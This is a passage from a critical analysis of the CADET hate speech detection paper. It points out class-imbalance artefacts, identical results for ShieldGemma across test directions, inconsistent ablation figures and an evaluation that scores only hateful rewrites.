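| CADET | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.815 |

CADET did best on all four datasets. Its developers report an average lead of 13% over the next best model, but by their table it is 16%.

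#### Scores that flagging everything would match

BERT's result on AbuseEval casts doubt on the comparison. Its precision was 0.14 and its recall 1.00, which is what a program that flags every post would score if 14% of the posts were hateful. That program's F1 would be 0.25 on the hateful class and zero on the harmless class, for a macro-F1 of 0.12. The 0.25 in the table is therefore not a macro average, although the developers say they measured macro-F1.

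The make-up of AbuseEval may explain BERT's 14% precision. Its developers report about 1,590 implicit hateful tweets, 3,050 explicit ones and 9,460 harmless ones. If all the harmless tweets went into the implicit half, 14% of that half would be hateful, the same as BERT's precision. The explicit half would contain hardly any harmless tweets, so a classifier trained on it would learn to flag everything.

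The results in the other direction also fit this explanation. After training on the implicit half, BERT and three similar models all had a precision of 0.98 on the explicit half but caught only 44% to 48% of the hateful tweets. If nearly every tweet in the test is hateful, even flagging tweets at random would give a precision that high.

BERT's poor results are more likely due to an uneven class split than to reliance on explicit wording, the cause CADET's developers give. A classifier that relied on slurs would miss implicit hate, but BERT flagged all of it. CADET's training compensated for uneven classes with balanced sampling and extra weight on the rarer class. The developers describe no such correction for the other models, and this difference may account for part of CADET's lead.

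#### The two moderation models

The comparisons with larger moderation models are even less informative. ShieldGemma's precision, recall and F1 are identical in both directions on three of the four datasets. Two different sets of posts are very unlikely to produce the same nine figures, so the developers probably tested it on the same posts each time. Llama Prompt Guard 2 scored between 0 and 0.05, but Meta built it to detect attempts to manipulate a language model through its prompt, so its low scores are not evidence about models designed to detect hate speech.

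#### Removing parts of CADET

CADET's developers report an average F1 of 0.885 for training on implicit hate and testing on explicit hate. Their text gives CADET 0.90 on AbuseEval, but their table gives 0.99, which would raise the average to 0.91. They also use 0.99 as the starting point in their test of CADET's components.

| Losses removed | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | 0.75 |
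| Target | 0.90 |
| Target, style, orthogonality, adversarial and reconstruction | 0.94 |
| The same five, counterfactual and recovery of the original | 0.89 |
| Reconstruction | 0.86 |
| Reconstruction and bell-curve penalty | 0.99 |

The developers conclude that each loss has a distinct role. Yet removing five losses together did less damage than removing the target loss alone, and removing the bell-curve penalty as well as the reconstruction loss undid the damage completely. Losses can depend on one another, so their effects need not add up, but variation between training runs would explain the pattern more simply. Of the losses removed one at a time, the counterfactual loss made the biggest difference, although its formula as printed always equals zero.

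Precision stayed at 0.97 or 0.98 in every version of CADET, while recall ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. If 98% of the test posts were hateful, a program that flagged every post would match the full model's score of 0.99. In that case, the test couldn't show whether a component helps CADET recognise hate or only makes it flag more posts.

#### Rewriting explicit hate as implicit hate

A better-designed experiment changed the style and tried to keep everything else the same. GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets to remove slurs and open insults, and the developers kept the 375 rewrites that preserved the meaning and the target. Among models trained only on explicit hate, CADET scored 0.76 on these rewrites, HATE-WATCH 0.68, PEACE 0.63 and HateBERT 0.56.

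However, all 375 scored rewrites are hateful. The developers also had harmless versions written, to check that the models weren't flagging every rewritten text, but left them out of the scores. A model can't raise a false alarm on a hateful post, so the model that flags the most posts scores highest. Including the harmless versions would show whether CADET can tell hateful rewrites from harmless ones.

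#### Looking inside the components

The developers also plotted CADET's four components and found that only motivation clearly separated hateful posts from harmless ones. This is expected, because CADET learned to predict the hate label from motivation alone. A component full of shortcuts could separate the training classes just as well.

CADET's example outputs raise doubts about its target component. CADET identified immigration status as the target of one post with a probability of 0.01, and race as the target of another with 0.10. A probability of 0.01 can be the highest only if there are dozens of options, so the component's predictions seem to have been close to random.

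All the comparisons among the four models come from the group that built them. A shorter workshop version of *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* repeats the main results and adds no test on a new platform.
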